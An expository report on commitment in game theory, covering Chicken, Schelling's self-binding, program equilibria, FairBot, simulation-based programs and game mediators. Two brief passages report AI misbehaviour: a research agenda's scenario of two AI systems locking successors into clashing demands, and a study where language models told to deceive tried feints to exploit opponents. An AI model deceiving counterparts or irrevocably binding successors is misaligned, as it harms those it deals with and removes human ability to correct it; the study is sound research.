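# Commitment protocols, virtual delegates and safe Pareto improvements

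## Games, commitments and acting through a delegate

In game theory, a player makes a commitment by visibly and irreversibly giving up some freedom of choice before a game starts. A commitment protocol lets several players commit together. A player can commit to a single action or to a policy, a rule fixed in advance that then chooses actions in the player's place. Economists have studied commitment since Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of competing firms and Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining in the 1950s. Computer scientists later studied policies in the form of programs that read one another. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how a game is played that is certain to leave every party at least as well off as before.

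In this report, the base game is the game whose outcomes the parties care about, before anyone adds a commitment to it. A party with a stake in the base game is a principal, and whoever or whatever chooses the action for a principal is that principal's delegate.

### The game of Chicken

A normal-form game specifies the players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time. When the outcome depends on chance, each player cares about their expected payoff.

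In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can Dare (drive straight on) or Swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version that contains these payoffs, with driver 1's number first:

| | Driver 2 dares | Driver 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Driver 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

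If driver 2 swerves, driver 1 does better by daring (5 against 3). If driver 2 dares, driver 1 does better by swerving (1 against −9). Each driver's best reply is the opposite of what the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria without randomness: (Dare, Swerve) and (Swerve, Dare). The friendly outcome (Swerve, Swerve) is not an equilibrium, because either driver would gain by switching to Dare.

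The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the drivers randomise. Suppose driver 2 dares with probability p. Daring then earns driver 1 an average of −9p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 14p, and swerving earns her p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which happens at p = 1/6. The game is symmetric, so each driver dares with probability 1/6 and has an expected payoff of 3 − 2/6 = 8/3. They crash with probability 1/36, a little under 3%.

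A game is easier to predict when each player has an action that strictly dominates the others, meaning that it earns the player more whatever the other players do. Neither action dominates in Chicken, but if the payoff for a crash rises from −9 to 2, Dare dominates Swerve. It earns 2 rather than 1 when the other driver dares, and 5 rather than 3 when the other driver swerves. Both drivers then dare and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had swerved. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Dare as "Defect" and Swerve as "Cooperate". *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) describes the same change in a version of Chicken where two countries may mobilise over territory. The game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if a country would rather fight than back down in humiliation.

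Theorists usually assume that players avoid strictly dominated actions, and delete such actions from the game. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, player 2 has a third action, Concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0 whatever player 1 does. Swerve would give player 2 either 1 or 3, so it strictly dominates Concede, and deleting Concede leaves ordinary Chicken. Deleting one action can make others dominated, so theorists repeat the process until no dominated actions remain. The result is called the reduced game.

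An outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if every player does at least as well in it, and a strict Pareto improvement if at least one player also does better. In Chicken, each of the other three outcomes is a strict Pareto improvement on the crash, but none of those three is a Pareto improvement on another. For example, going from (3, 3) to (5, 1) helps driver 1 but hurts driver 2. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold the player to if the player knows their strategy and replies as well as possible. Driver 1's minimax payoff is 1, because the worst driver 2 can do to her is dare, and her best reply is to swerve. According to *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern motivated such values in zero-sum games by supposing that a player commits to a strategy.

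### Why competent players can still collide

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic argument for Nash equilibrium. If everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would want to deviate from it, and the belief would undermine itself. This argument is powerful when a game has only one equilibrium, but Chicken has three, and the argument does not favour any of them. Choosing among multiple equilibria is the problem of equilibrium selection.

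Suppose driver 1 expects the equilibrium in which she dares, and driver 2 expects the one in which he does. Each plays a best reply to that expectation, so both dare and they crash. Both understand the game, but their expectations don't match, and reasoning better about the payoffs would not obviously have helped.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to solve this by looking for a rule that selects a single equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. The payoffs in Chicken are symmetric, so such a rule cannot favour either driver and has to select the mixed equilibrium, in which the drivers sometimes crash. In games like this, conflict becomes more frequent as the loss from it gets smaller. Myerson describes a similar game in which two people can each claim an asset worth 99 or defer, and if both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. In the mixed equilibrium each claims with probability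 0.99, so they fight about 98% of the time and each has an expected payoff of zero.

Schelling's own answer was the focal point, a feature of the situation that leads everyone to expect the same equilibrium. He found by experiment that people are good at coordinating this way. For example, most people choose 1 when asked to name the same positive whole number as a stranger. A custom that the car going uphill has priority would settle Chicken in the same way. But focal points depend on shared culture and context, so two parties who meet for the first time over something valuable may have none, or may each see a different one.

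Talking beforehand is of limited help. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) summarises Matthew Rabin's result that players who bargain after such talk are guaranteed a certain minimum payoff if they know each other's strategies exactly, but not otherwise. A driver who wants the other to swerve also has good reason to announce that she will dare, whatever she really expects.

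The drivers could make a binding agreement to toss a coin to decide who dares and who swerves. This would give each an average of 3 and rule out a crash, a Pareto improvement on the mixed equilibrium (8/3 each). But Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that if each driver expects to dare while the other swerves, neither will find the coin attractive. Each expects 5, and no outcome of the game gives them more than 6 in total. Whether the agreement is an improvement therefore depends on the default, meaning how the drivers would have played without it, and they disagree about what that is.

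### Binding oneself

A player can also try to settle the matter alone by making a commitment. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He later recalled in a note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, but not the book itself.

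His example is a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. With the forfeit, any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him, so he really would walk away. He shows the seller the bet, and the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

The same move works in Chicken. If driver 1 visibly locks her steering wheel, driver 2 knows that she cannot swerve. He gets −9 if he dares and 1 if he swerves, so he swerves and she gets 5. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes the power to commit in such a game as equivalent to having the first move. Driver 1 could instead use a fine for swerving. Against a driver who dares, swerving is worth 10 more to her than crashing, so only a fine above 10 commits her.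 With a fine of 5, she would still prefer to swerve, and the fine would only lower her payoff.

Economists call committing first Stackelberg leadership. In von Stackelberg's model, a firm that can fix its output before its rival does better than it would if both chose at once. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) gives two requirements for this kind of leadership, which are that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees the commitment before moving. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that under these conditions the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as those in the simultaneous game. Their theorem assumes that only one player leads, so it doesn't cover cases where both try to commit first.

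Schelling also saw this problem and imagined two people bargaining by letter. Each offer binds its author when signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign before either letter arrives, leaving them bound to incompatible positions and unable to make a sale. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, describes a modern version in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can verify what the other has done.

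In Chicken, two drivers who both lock their wheels will crash, so deciding whether to lock is itself a game. Suppose that both decide at the same moment, that a driver who has not locked sees the other's lock and swerves, and that if neither locks they play the mixed equilibrium. Then each driver gets −9 if both lock and 8/3 if neither does. If only one locks, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. This is Chicken again with 8/3 in place of 3. In its mixed equilibrium each driver locks with probability 7/37, and the total chance of a crash, including crashes when neither locks, is 2/37, or about 5.4%. That is nearly double the 2.8% of the original game. Giving both drivers the ability to commit, with no way to coordinate its use, therefore makes both worse off, lowering each one's expected payoff from 2.67 to 2.35.

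Schelling distinguished committing to an action, such as locking the wheel, from making a threat, which commits a player to a particular response if the other player does a certain thing. Driver 1 might bind herself to dare if driver 2 dares and to swerve if he swerves, provided she can see his move in time. Driver 2 then chooses between −9 and 3, so he swerves, and both get 3. The retaliation need not be certain. If she dares in response to his daring with probability r, he expects 5 − 14r from daring, which falls below 3 once r exceeds 1/7. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences makes the same point in its example of two countries, where a high enough chance of retaliation deters. The conditional commitment gives driver 1 less than locking the wheel would (3 rather than 5), but it leaves driver 2 better off.

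### Virtual delegates

Once driver 1 has locked her wheel, her preferences no longer affect the game. She would still rather swerve than crash, but knowing this doesn't help driver 2, because he is now effectively playing against the lock. A virtual delegate works the same way. It is a policy that a principal commits to in advance, and it then acts in the game as if it were a separate player. The term is a descriptive label for what various papers call a program, a contract or a mediator.

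Schelling treated delegation to people in the same way, as handing one's decision to an agent who becomes another player. In his example, one player moves second and gets a payoff of 1, because the opponent can foresee the reply. If the player instead irrevocably hands the move to a third party with different payoffs, who would reply differently, the opponent foresees this and changes course. The original player then gets 5, and keeps 3 after giving the third party its share of 2.

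Delegates differ in how much they decide for themselves. Some follow a fixed rule, such as a locked steering wheel or an agent ordered to pay $16,000 and no more. Others use judgement to pursue an objective the principal has assigned. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two parliaments in dispute over an oil-rich desert, each with an expert commission. A parliament could order its commission to send the army. More plausibly, it trusts the commission's judgement above its own and tells the commission to make whatever demands it thinks best for the country.

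The objective assigned to a delegate need not match what the principal wants. If driver 1 hires a chauffeur and promises him her own payoffs from the table, except that he receives 2 for a crash, Dare becomes dominant for him, and hiring him has the same effect as locking the wheel. If she instead promises him exactly her own payoffs, he faces exactly her problem. If driver 2 then hires a chauffeur on the same terms, the two chauffeurs can crash for the same reason their employers could, even if both are excellent. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the same point about their commissions, which may fail to settle on the same equilibrium however brilliant they are. Safe Pareto improvements build on this kind of delegation by changing the delegates' objectives while leaving them to judge how to play.

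Either kind of delegate changes the other side's behaviour only if it is binding. Schelling noticed that the seller can undo the house buyer's bet by paying the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A delegate's commitment is also weak if the principal can telephone the chauffeur halfway down the road. One old remedy is to send a messenger with a final offer while the principal stays too far away to revise it before time runs out.

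The other side must also see the delegate before making its own choice. Locking the wheel in secret doesn't change what driver 2 does. Driver 2 also needs evidence that the wheel is locked, since a driver with an unlocked wheel would make the same claim. Much of the theory assumes this problem is already solved. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) notes that work on programs that play for their owners generally assumes each side can read the other's program without using any resources.

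To help both sides, a delegate must also be able to base its actions on what the others have committed to. Suppose driver 1 commits to swerving, hoping to reach (3, 3). Driver 2's best reply is to dare, which leaves her with 1. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) observes that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no unconditional commitment by one player leads to mutual cooperation, because defecting is the other's best reply to any action. Driver 1 can avoid this problem with a conditional commitment to swerve if driver 2 has adopted the same policy and to dare otherwise. Both get 3 if he adopts it, but if he does not, he can get at most 1, by swerving. Adopting the policy is therefore a best reply, and the two policies form a program equilibrium.

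The same device would also support other bargains. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe folk theorems that hold for many forms of commitment. Under these theorems, any feasible set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium as long as each player gets at least what they could guarantee alone. In Chicken each driver can guarantee 1, so (3, 3), (5, 1) and (1, 5) all qualify, and the drivers still have to agree on which policy to sign.

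## Conditional commitments that read one another

If a driver in Chicken commits to swerving only against a copy of her own policy, that policy must be able to inspect the other driver's. Game theorists study such policies in program games. The principals simultaneously submit computer programs, each of which takes the text of the others as input and outputs an action in the base game. The programs play the base game once, and the principals get the resulting payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so no principal could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

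### A program that looks for its own copy

In Daniel Filan's interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each of two players can either raise their own payoff by 1 (defect) or raise the other's by 3 (cooperate):

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

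Each player always gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so both defect and get 1 each. Letting programs choose for the players changes nothing if the programs don't read each other. But suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate; otherwise defect." The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If player 2 submits any other program, player 1's program defects, and player 2 gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so this is a program equilibrium.

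In the base game, a player gains by defecting because the other player's action stays the same. In the program game, a player can switch to defecting only by submitting a different program, and the other program's action can change in response. Player 2's deviation therefore leads to payoffs of (1, 1), so he gets 1 instead of the 4 he hoped for.

Several people have invented program games. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces them to a 1984 paper by McAfee, while *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) credits a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard. Tennenholtz (2004) developed the general theory in *Program Equilibrium*, starting from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The equality program uses both roles because it compares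 two files and then acts on the result.

### Tennenholtz's theorem

Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. A combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can reach it with independent mixed strategies and it gives each player at least their minimax payoff.

To show that these conditions are enough, pick any mixed strategies that meet them as the target. For each player, also pick a punishment, meaning strategies the others can use to hold that player to the minimax payoff. All principals then submit the same program, whose text lists the target strategies and every punishment. When the program runs for a player, it compares its own text with that of each other program in turn. If it finds one that differs, it plays its part in punishing the player who submitted it. If they all match, it plays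 its part of the target.

When everyone submits this text, the programs play the target. If one player submits something else, all the other programs carry out that player's punishment. Even if the deviating program reads the others and finds the best reply, the deviator gets at most their minimax payoff, which is what a best reply to the punishment yields. The target gives every player at least their minimax payoff, so nobody gains by deviating.

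No other payoffs are possible in equilibrium. The programs randomise independently, so they can only produce payoffs that independent mixed strategies can reach. In a two-player game, each player can submit a program that ignores its input and plays whichever mixed strategy guarantees the most. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this guarantee equals the minimax payoff. A player getting less could therefore gain by switching to such a program, so the original programs would not be in equilibrium.

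The minimax payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma above is 1, and the theorem allows some lopsided bargains. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With these payoffs, the first player gets 1.8 and the second gets 3.4. The first player accepts this because any other program would trigger permanent defection and a payoff of 1. The second player could cooperate as little as a third of the time, which would leave the first with exactly 1.

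### Correlated play and device spaces

Players who randomise independently can lose much of what they could share. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which each of two players can fight or relinquish. If one fights and the other relinquishes, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both relinquish. If each independently fights with probability p, each expects 2p² + 10p(1 − p), which peaks at 3⅛ when p = 5/8. Tossing a coin to decide who fights would give each an average of 5, but it requires the players' actions to be correlated.

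Kalai and colleagues reach such outcomes with a more general model, in which each player chooses a commitment device from a fixed set. A device specifies an action in response to each device the other player might choose. The two sets of devices and their responses form a device space. Devices can be computer programs, contracts, newspaper advertisements or people hired to act for someone. In one example, a divorcing couple can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, while tough lawyers are always aggressive. If the couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, both hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium. Either spouse can still play the base game without committing, by using a neutral device that plays a chosen action without revealing it to the other side. Kalai and colleagues call a device space that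 includes these neutral devices voluntary.

They prove a folk theorem for finite two-player games. Every such game has a single voluntary device space whose equilibria cover all payoffs that the players can reach with correlated play and that give each player at least the minimax payoff. The proof uses devices with three parts: a plan that assigns a probability to each outcome, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans match, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part, and use the remainder to draw an outcome from the plan. If one player picks a number uniformly at random, the remainder is uniform whatever the other picks, so neither player can bias the draw and they don't need an outsider to make it.

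If the plans differ, each device plays its fallback action. In equilibrium, each player draws this action in advance from a strategy that limits the other player to their minimax payoff. In the fighting game, the fallback is to fight, so a player who rejects the even-odds plan gets at most 2 instead of 5.

The players in this model randomise when they choose a device, whereas Tennenholtz's programs randomise when they choose an action. Kalai and colleagues point out that a device always outputs a single definite action, so their devices are in one way simpler than the programs, even though the devices reach more payoffs.

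### When each policy waits for the other

The equality program treats the other program as text and never runs it. A program that instead runs the other program and copies its action may never finish. If both players submit such a program, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end.

Conditional promises can fail in the same way without computers. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price $50 below whatever the other charges. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who each promise to match the other's action could either both cooperate or both defect. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome satisfies both promises. In 1971, Nigel Howard tried to avoid this circularity with a hierarchy of "metagames", in which each level of commitments could respond only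 to the level below. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the hierarchy's complexity may explain why it found few applications.

Comparing texts avoids the circle because the text is fixed before any program runs. Kalai and colleagues' devices work for the same reason, since they respond to the other player's device and not to the action it produces. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* instead allows general programs but reduces a player's payoff for every step of computation, so running forever is never worthwhile.

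When programs compare texts, trivial differences can prevent cooperation. Suppose player 2 writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", which means the same as player 1's program. The texts don't match, so both programs defect. An extra space would have the same effect. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* makes the same criticism of devices that respond to another device's identity, because they can't cooperate with a different device that would make the same decisions.

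Looser text checks can be fooled. Oesterheld told Filan about a programming tournament, held around 2014, in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained such words but defected anyway. An exact comparison can't be fooled this way, but it works only if the players have already agreed on every character.

### Proving that the other will cooperate

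In 2014, Barasz and colleagues proposed FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, even though each one's action depends on a fact about the other's, which seems to create the same endless circle. Löb's theorem says that if an ordinary mathematical system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for a particular statement S, it can also prove S. The system cannot prove that conditional for every statement, because it cannot prove that its own proofs are always reliable.

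If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate too. The proof system can establish this from the programs' code, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable, so both searches succeed and the programs cooperate.

A player facing FairBot has no reason to submit a program that defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so a program that defects gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3. Spaces and reordered lines don't matter, because they don't change what the other program does.

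The original argument assumes an unlimited search, which no real computer can complete. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of Löb's theorem still holds when each program checks only proofs up to a certain length. The two programs can have different limits, provided both are high enough. The outcome depends more on what the programs search for. If each instead searched for a proof that its opponent defects, and defected on finding one, the same reasoning would make both copies defect. Cooper and colleagues also object that, in practice, proving anything about a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

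### Simulating the other with a way to stop

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) keeps the idea of running the other program but gives the chain of simulations a way to end. With a small probability e, the paper's program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against this same program and copies the opponent's move.

If both players submit this program, each simulation may start another, but each run has probability e of ending the chain by cooperating. The chain ends with probability 1, after an average of 1/e program runs. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies its move, and so on back to the start. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

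To see when this deters defection, suppose player 1 submits Oesterheld's program and player 2's program defects against it with probability d. The simulated copy of player 2's program receives the same input as the real one, so it also defects with probability d. Player 1's program therefore defects with probability (1 − e)d. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, player 2 gets 3 whenever player 1 cooperates, plus 1 whenever he himself defects. His expected payoff is

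3[1 − (1 − e)d] + d = 3 − (2 − 3e)d.

If e is below 2/3, any defection lowers player 2's payoff. At exactly 2/3 he is indifferent, and above that he does best by always defecting. Two copies of the program therefore form an equilibrium whenever e is at most 2/3. The choice of e within this range is a trade-off between running time and the cost of meeting a program that always defects:

| e | Average runs when both use the program | Payoff of a program that always defects | Payoff of Oesterheld's program against it |
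|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, mentions these potentially long running times as a weakness. But the program responds to small deviations in proportion. If e is 0.1 and the opponent cooperates 95% of the time, the program cooperates 95.5% of the time, whereas the equality program would always defect. It can also respond to an opposing program that nobody understands, as long as it can run that program.

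The method can fail with three players. A program that simulates both opponents starts an average of 2 − 2e new simulations, which is more than one when e is below a half, so the simulations can multiply forever. Simulating one opponent at random doesn't always work either, as Cooper and colleagues show with an example. Players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves, and player 1 can move 3 from one of them to the other. If all three cooperate, each gets 6. If player 2 defects, he gets 11 if nobody responds and 8 if only player 1 responds, by taking 3 from him. His payoff falls to 5 only if player 3 also defects in response. Player 1 then has to know which of them defected first in order to punish the right one.

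Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below e, and treats this count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it plays an opening move. Otherwise it simulates every program in the earlier rounds by giving them the sequence with its beginning cut off, then responds to the resulting history. The simulations can't go deeper than the count, so they end.

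With shared randomness, these programs can reach every payoff profile that is feasible with correlated play and gives each player strictly more than their minimax payoff. Cooper and colleagues also proved that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot reach all the payoff profiles in Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which profiles they can reach in that case is an open question.

### Committing through changed preferences

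Amartya Sen and Werner Raub took a different approach, in which a principal commits by changing what their delegate wants. As Oesterheld and Conitzer describe it, each principal in the Prisoner's Dilemma can tell their delegate to prefer cooperating if the other delegate cooperates, and defecting otherwise. In the game above, a principal could do this by raising the delegate's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 5 and leaving the other payoffs unchanged.

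If both principals do this, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, because a delegate who switched to defecting would get 4 instead of 5. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, but both delegates prefer mutual cooperation. If only one principal changes their delegate's preferences, the other delegate still defects whatever the first does, and the first delegate's best reply is to defect as well. The principal who made the change then gets 1, the same as without it.

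This method avoids the endless circle because each delegate's preferences are about the game's outcomes, not the other delegate's reasoning. But each delegate must know the other's preferences, and both must settle on the better of the two equilibria. Once the principals have submitted the equality program, by contrast, the delegates have no equilibrium to choose.

### Language models that write the programs

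Until recently, people wrote almost all the programs in this literature. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write them. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84% with all the names in the code scrambled. The models did worse on strategies that randomise. The test is easier than a program game, because the opponent always cooperates and doesn't read any code.

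Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. After each match, each model could see its opponent's code and revise its own. Some models were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive models tried feints and other ways of exploiting their opponents, but did not do much better than them. But each match lasted ten rounds, so a program could also reward or punish its opponent's earlier moves without reading any code. The results therefore don't show how much reading the code contributed.

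### Agreeing on which program to submit

Program equilibria solve the Prisoner's Dilemma only if the players submit compatible programs, and the folk theorems allow many equilibria. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a seller and a buyer in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think the two are unlikely to manage this without talking, but fairly likely to if they can talk first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who fail to agree get 1 each, as they would have without programs.

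In Chicken, failing to agree can be much worse. Suppose driver 1 submits the equality program for (5, 1), the outcome in which she dares and driver 2 swerves, while driver 2 submits the one for (1, 5). Because the programs' texts differ, each carries out the punishment, which in Chicken is to dare. The drivers crash and get −9 each. The two programs belong to different program equilibria.

A designer could narrow the choice by offering only some commitments. Kalai and colleagues suggest device spaces that lead only to efficient or fair outcomes, and Xiong (2018) claims to prove, in the preliminary draft *Commitment Design*, that some commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency. But efficiency alone doesn't determine the outcome in Chicken, because (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3) are all efficient.

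The drivers could also choose a milder response to a mismatch, in which each program plays the base game as its driver would have played it anyway, instead of daring. If that default is the mixed equilibrium, a mismatch gives each driver an average of 8/3, and a driver who deviates gets the same average. The programs can then support (3, 3) but not (5, 1) or (1, 5), since a driver offered 1 would prefer the default. This narrows the choice considerably, but, as with the agreement to toss a coin, only if the drivers expect the same default.

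## Protocols and mediators that play for those who sign

The equality program works only if every principal submits exactly the same text. A simple remedy is to have someone else write the policy once and offer it to everybody, so that the principals only have to decide whether to sign.

### Game mediators

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, studied policies of this kind. A game mediator is a reliable device that offers to play the base game for anyone who hands over their move. It follows a rule published in advance, which can depend on who has signed. It cannot force anyone to join, and a player who stays out chooses an action as usual. (A human mediator, by contrast, only talks to the parties.)

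Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section and a mediator with this rule: "If both players sign, cooperate for both. If only one signs, defect for that player." Player 1's payoffs are then:

| | Player 2 signs | Player 2 stays out and defects | Player 2 stays out and cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 signs | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Player 1 stays out and defects | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Player 1 stays out and cooperates | 0 | 0 | 3 |

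Signing is never worse for player 1 than staying out, and it is strictly better if player 2 signs. Both players signing is therefore a mediated equilibrium, which *Mediated equilibria in load balancing games* defines as one where delegating to the mediator is a best response for every player. Both players staying out and defecting is also an equilibrium, but neither player risks anything by signing.

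In Chicken, signing is riskier. Suppose the mediator swerves for both drivers if both sign and dares for a lone signer. If driver 1 signs while driver 2 stays out and dares, they crash and she gets −9, when she could have got 1 by swerving. The mediator could instead swerve for a lone signer, but then driver 2 would stay out, dare and get 5. As a compromise, the mediator could dare for a lone signer with probability 1/7, just enough to make staying out no better than signing. A lone signer who meets a daring driver would then get about −0.4 on average.

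A strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. Few games have one. The Prisoner's Dilemma has none, because both players would gain by switching together from defection to cooperation. With the mediator, both signing is a strong equilibrium, because a player who alone declines to sign gets at most 1, and no outcome gives both players more than 3.

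*Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) credits Monderer and Tennenholtz with showing that several classes of mediators can guarantee a strong equilibrium. But in some games, no mediator can. Suppose three people can share 6 units, and any two of them can take the whole amount by naming each other and the same split. Whatever division a mediator proposes, the two who get least have at most 4 between them, so they can both gain by staying out and taking all 6.

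Mediators can also raise the total payoff. In a symmetric game, where the players are interchangeable, a theorem of Monderer and Tennenholtz implies that some mediated equilibrium achieves the best possible total. The result can fail when players differ. For example, if two players place jobs of different sizes on shared machines, and delays grow linearly with the load, the overall delay in the best mediated equilibrium can be about 21% above the optimum.

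A mediator's power also depends on its information. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, compared mediators that receive different information and found a natural class that can keep fair and efficient outcomes stable against deviations by groups. A mediator's rule for playing can also be learned. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside the agents it might play for. The training rewarded total welfare, subject to constraints that encouraged the agents to sign.

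### Asking for commitments in order

The designer of a mediator generally has to know the players' payoffs to write a good rule for it. In *Sequential Commitment Games*, Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2015) asked whether a designer without this knowledge could still bring about a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning one where no other outcome is better for everyone.

Their protocol is for games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. A game tree shows every point at which someone might have to decide. Before play begins, an organiser goes through these points in a fixed order and asks the player who would move at each one to commit to a particular move. The player can decline, but a commitment is public and irrevocable. The organiser then enforces the commitments during play. The analysis uses subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is a best reply from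 every point in the tree onwards, so nobody is swayed by a threat that the other player would not want to carry out.

Arieli and colleagues give the example of two parties in a coalition that vote in turn on two laws. Each law needs both parties' support, and each party badly wants its own law but would slightly prefer the other to fail. This gives the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Without commitments, party 2 blocks party 1's law whatever party 1 has done, so party 1 blocks party 2's law and each gets 1. Suppose instead that party 2 commits to supporting party 1's law at the point in the tree where party 1 has supported party 2's law. Party 1 then gets 3 if it supports party 2's law and 1 if it blocks it, so both laws pass. Party 2's commitment doesn't mention a promise by party 1, but it works like a conditional commitment because play reaches that point only if party 1 cooperates.

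In this game, any order of questions leads to (3, 3). In other games, the order matters. Suppose player 1 chooses Left or Right, and player 2 then chooses between two outcomes:

| Player 1's move | Player 2's options |
|---|---|
| Left | (1, 4) or (3, 3) |
| Right | (0, 0) or (2, 2) |

If the organiser asks player 1 first and she doesn't commit, player 2 will commit to (1, 4) after Left and (0, 0) after Right. Player 1 would then choose Left and get only 1. To avoid this, she commits to Right. Player 2 then picks (2, 2), and both miss out on (3, 3).

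Arieli and colleagues proved that with two players, one family of orders for requesting commitments always leads to an efficient outcome. In these orders, the organiser asks about each decision point only after all the points below it, and finishes one branch of the tree before starting another. By the time a player has to commit, the commitments further down have already determined where each available move leads. The theorem covers every two-player tree in which neither player is indifferent between two different outcomes. The organiser doesn't need to know the payoffs, or even which player moves at each point.

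But an efficient outcome can leave one player worse off than she would have been without commitments. In the Left-Right game, one order from this family starts with player 2, who commits to (1, 4) after Left and (0, 0) after Right. Player 1 then chooses Left, and the result is (1, 4), which is efficient. Without any commitments, player 2 would have picked (2, 2) after Right, so player 1 would have gone Right and got 2 instead of 1.

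The questions must also come one at a time. In another of the paper's games, player 1 can stop at (1, 1) or continue. Player 2 can then stop at (0, 3) or continue, in which case player 1 chooses between (3, 0) and (2, 2). If player 1 first commits to (2, 2), player 2 can safely commit to continuing, and both get 2. If they commit simultaneously, player 1 would rather keep (3, 0) available whenever player 2 promises to continue. Player 2 therefore does not promise to continue, and the game ends at (1, 1).

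With four players, the protocol can fail completely. In the paper's example, player 1 first chooses between two sides of the tree:

| Side of the tree | Who decides | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
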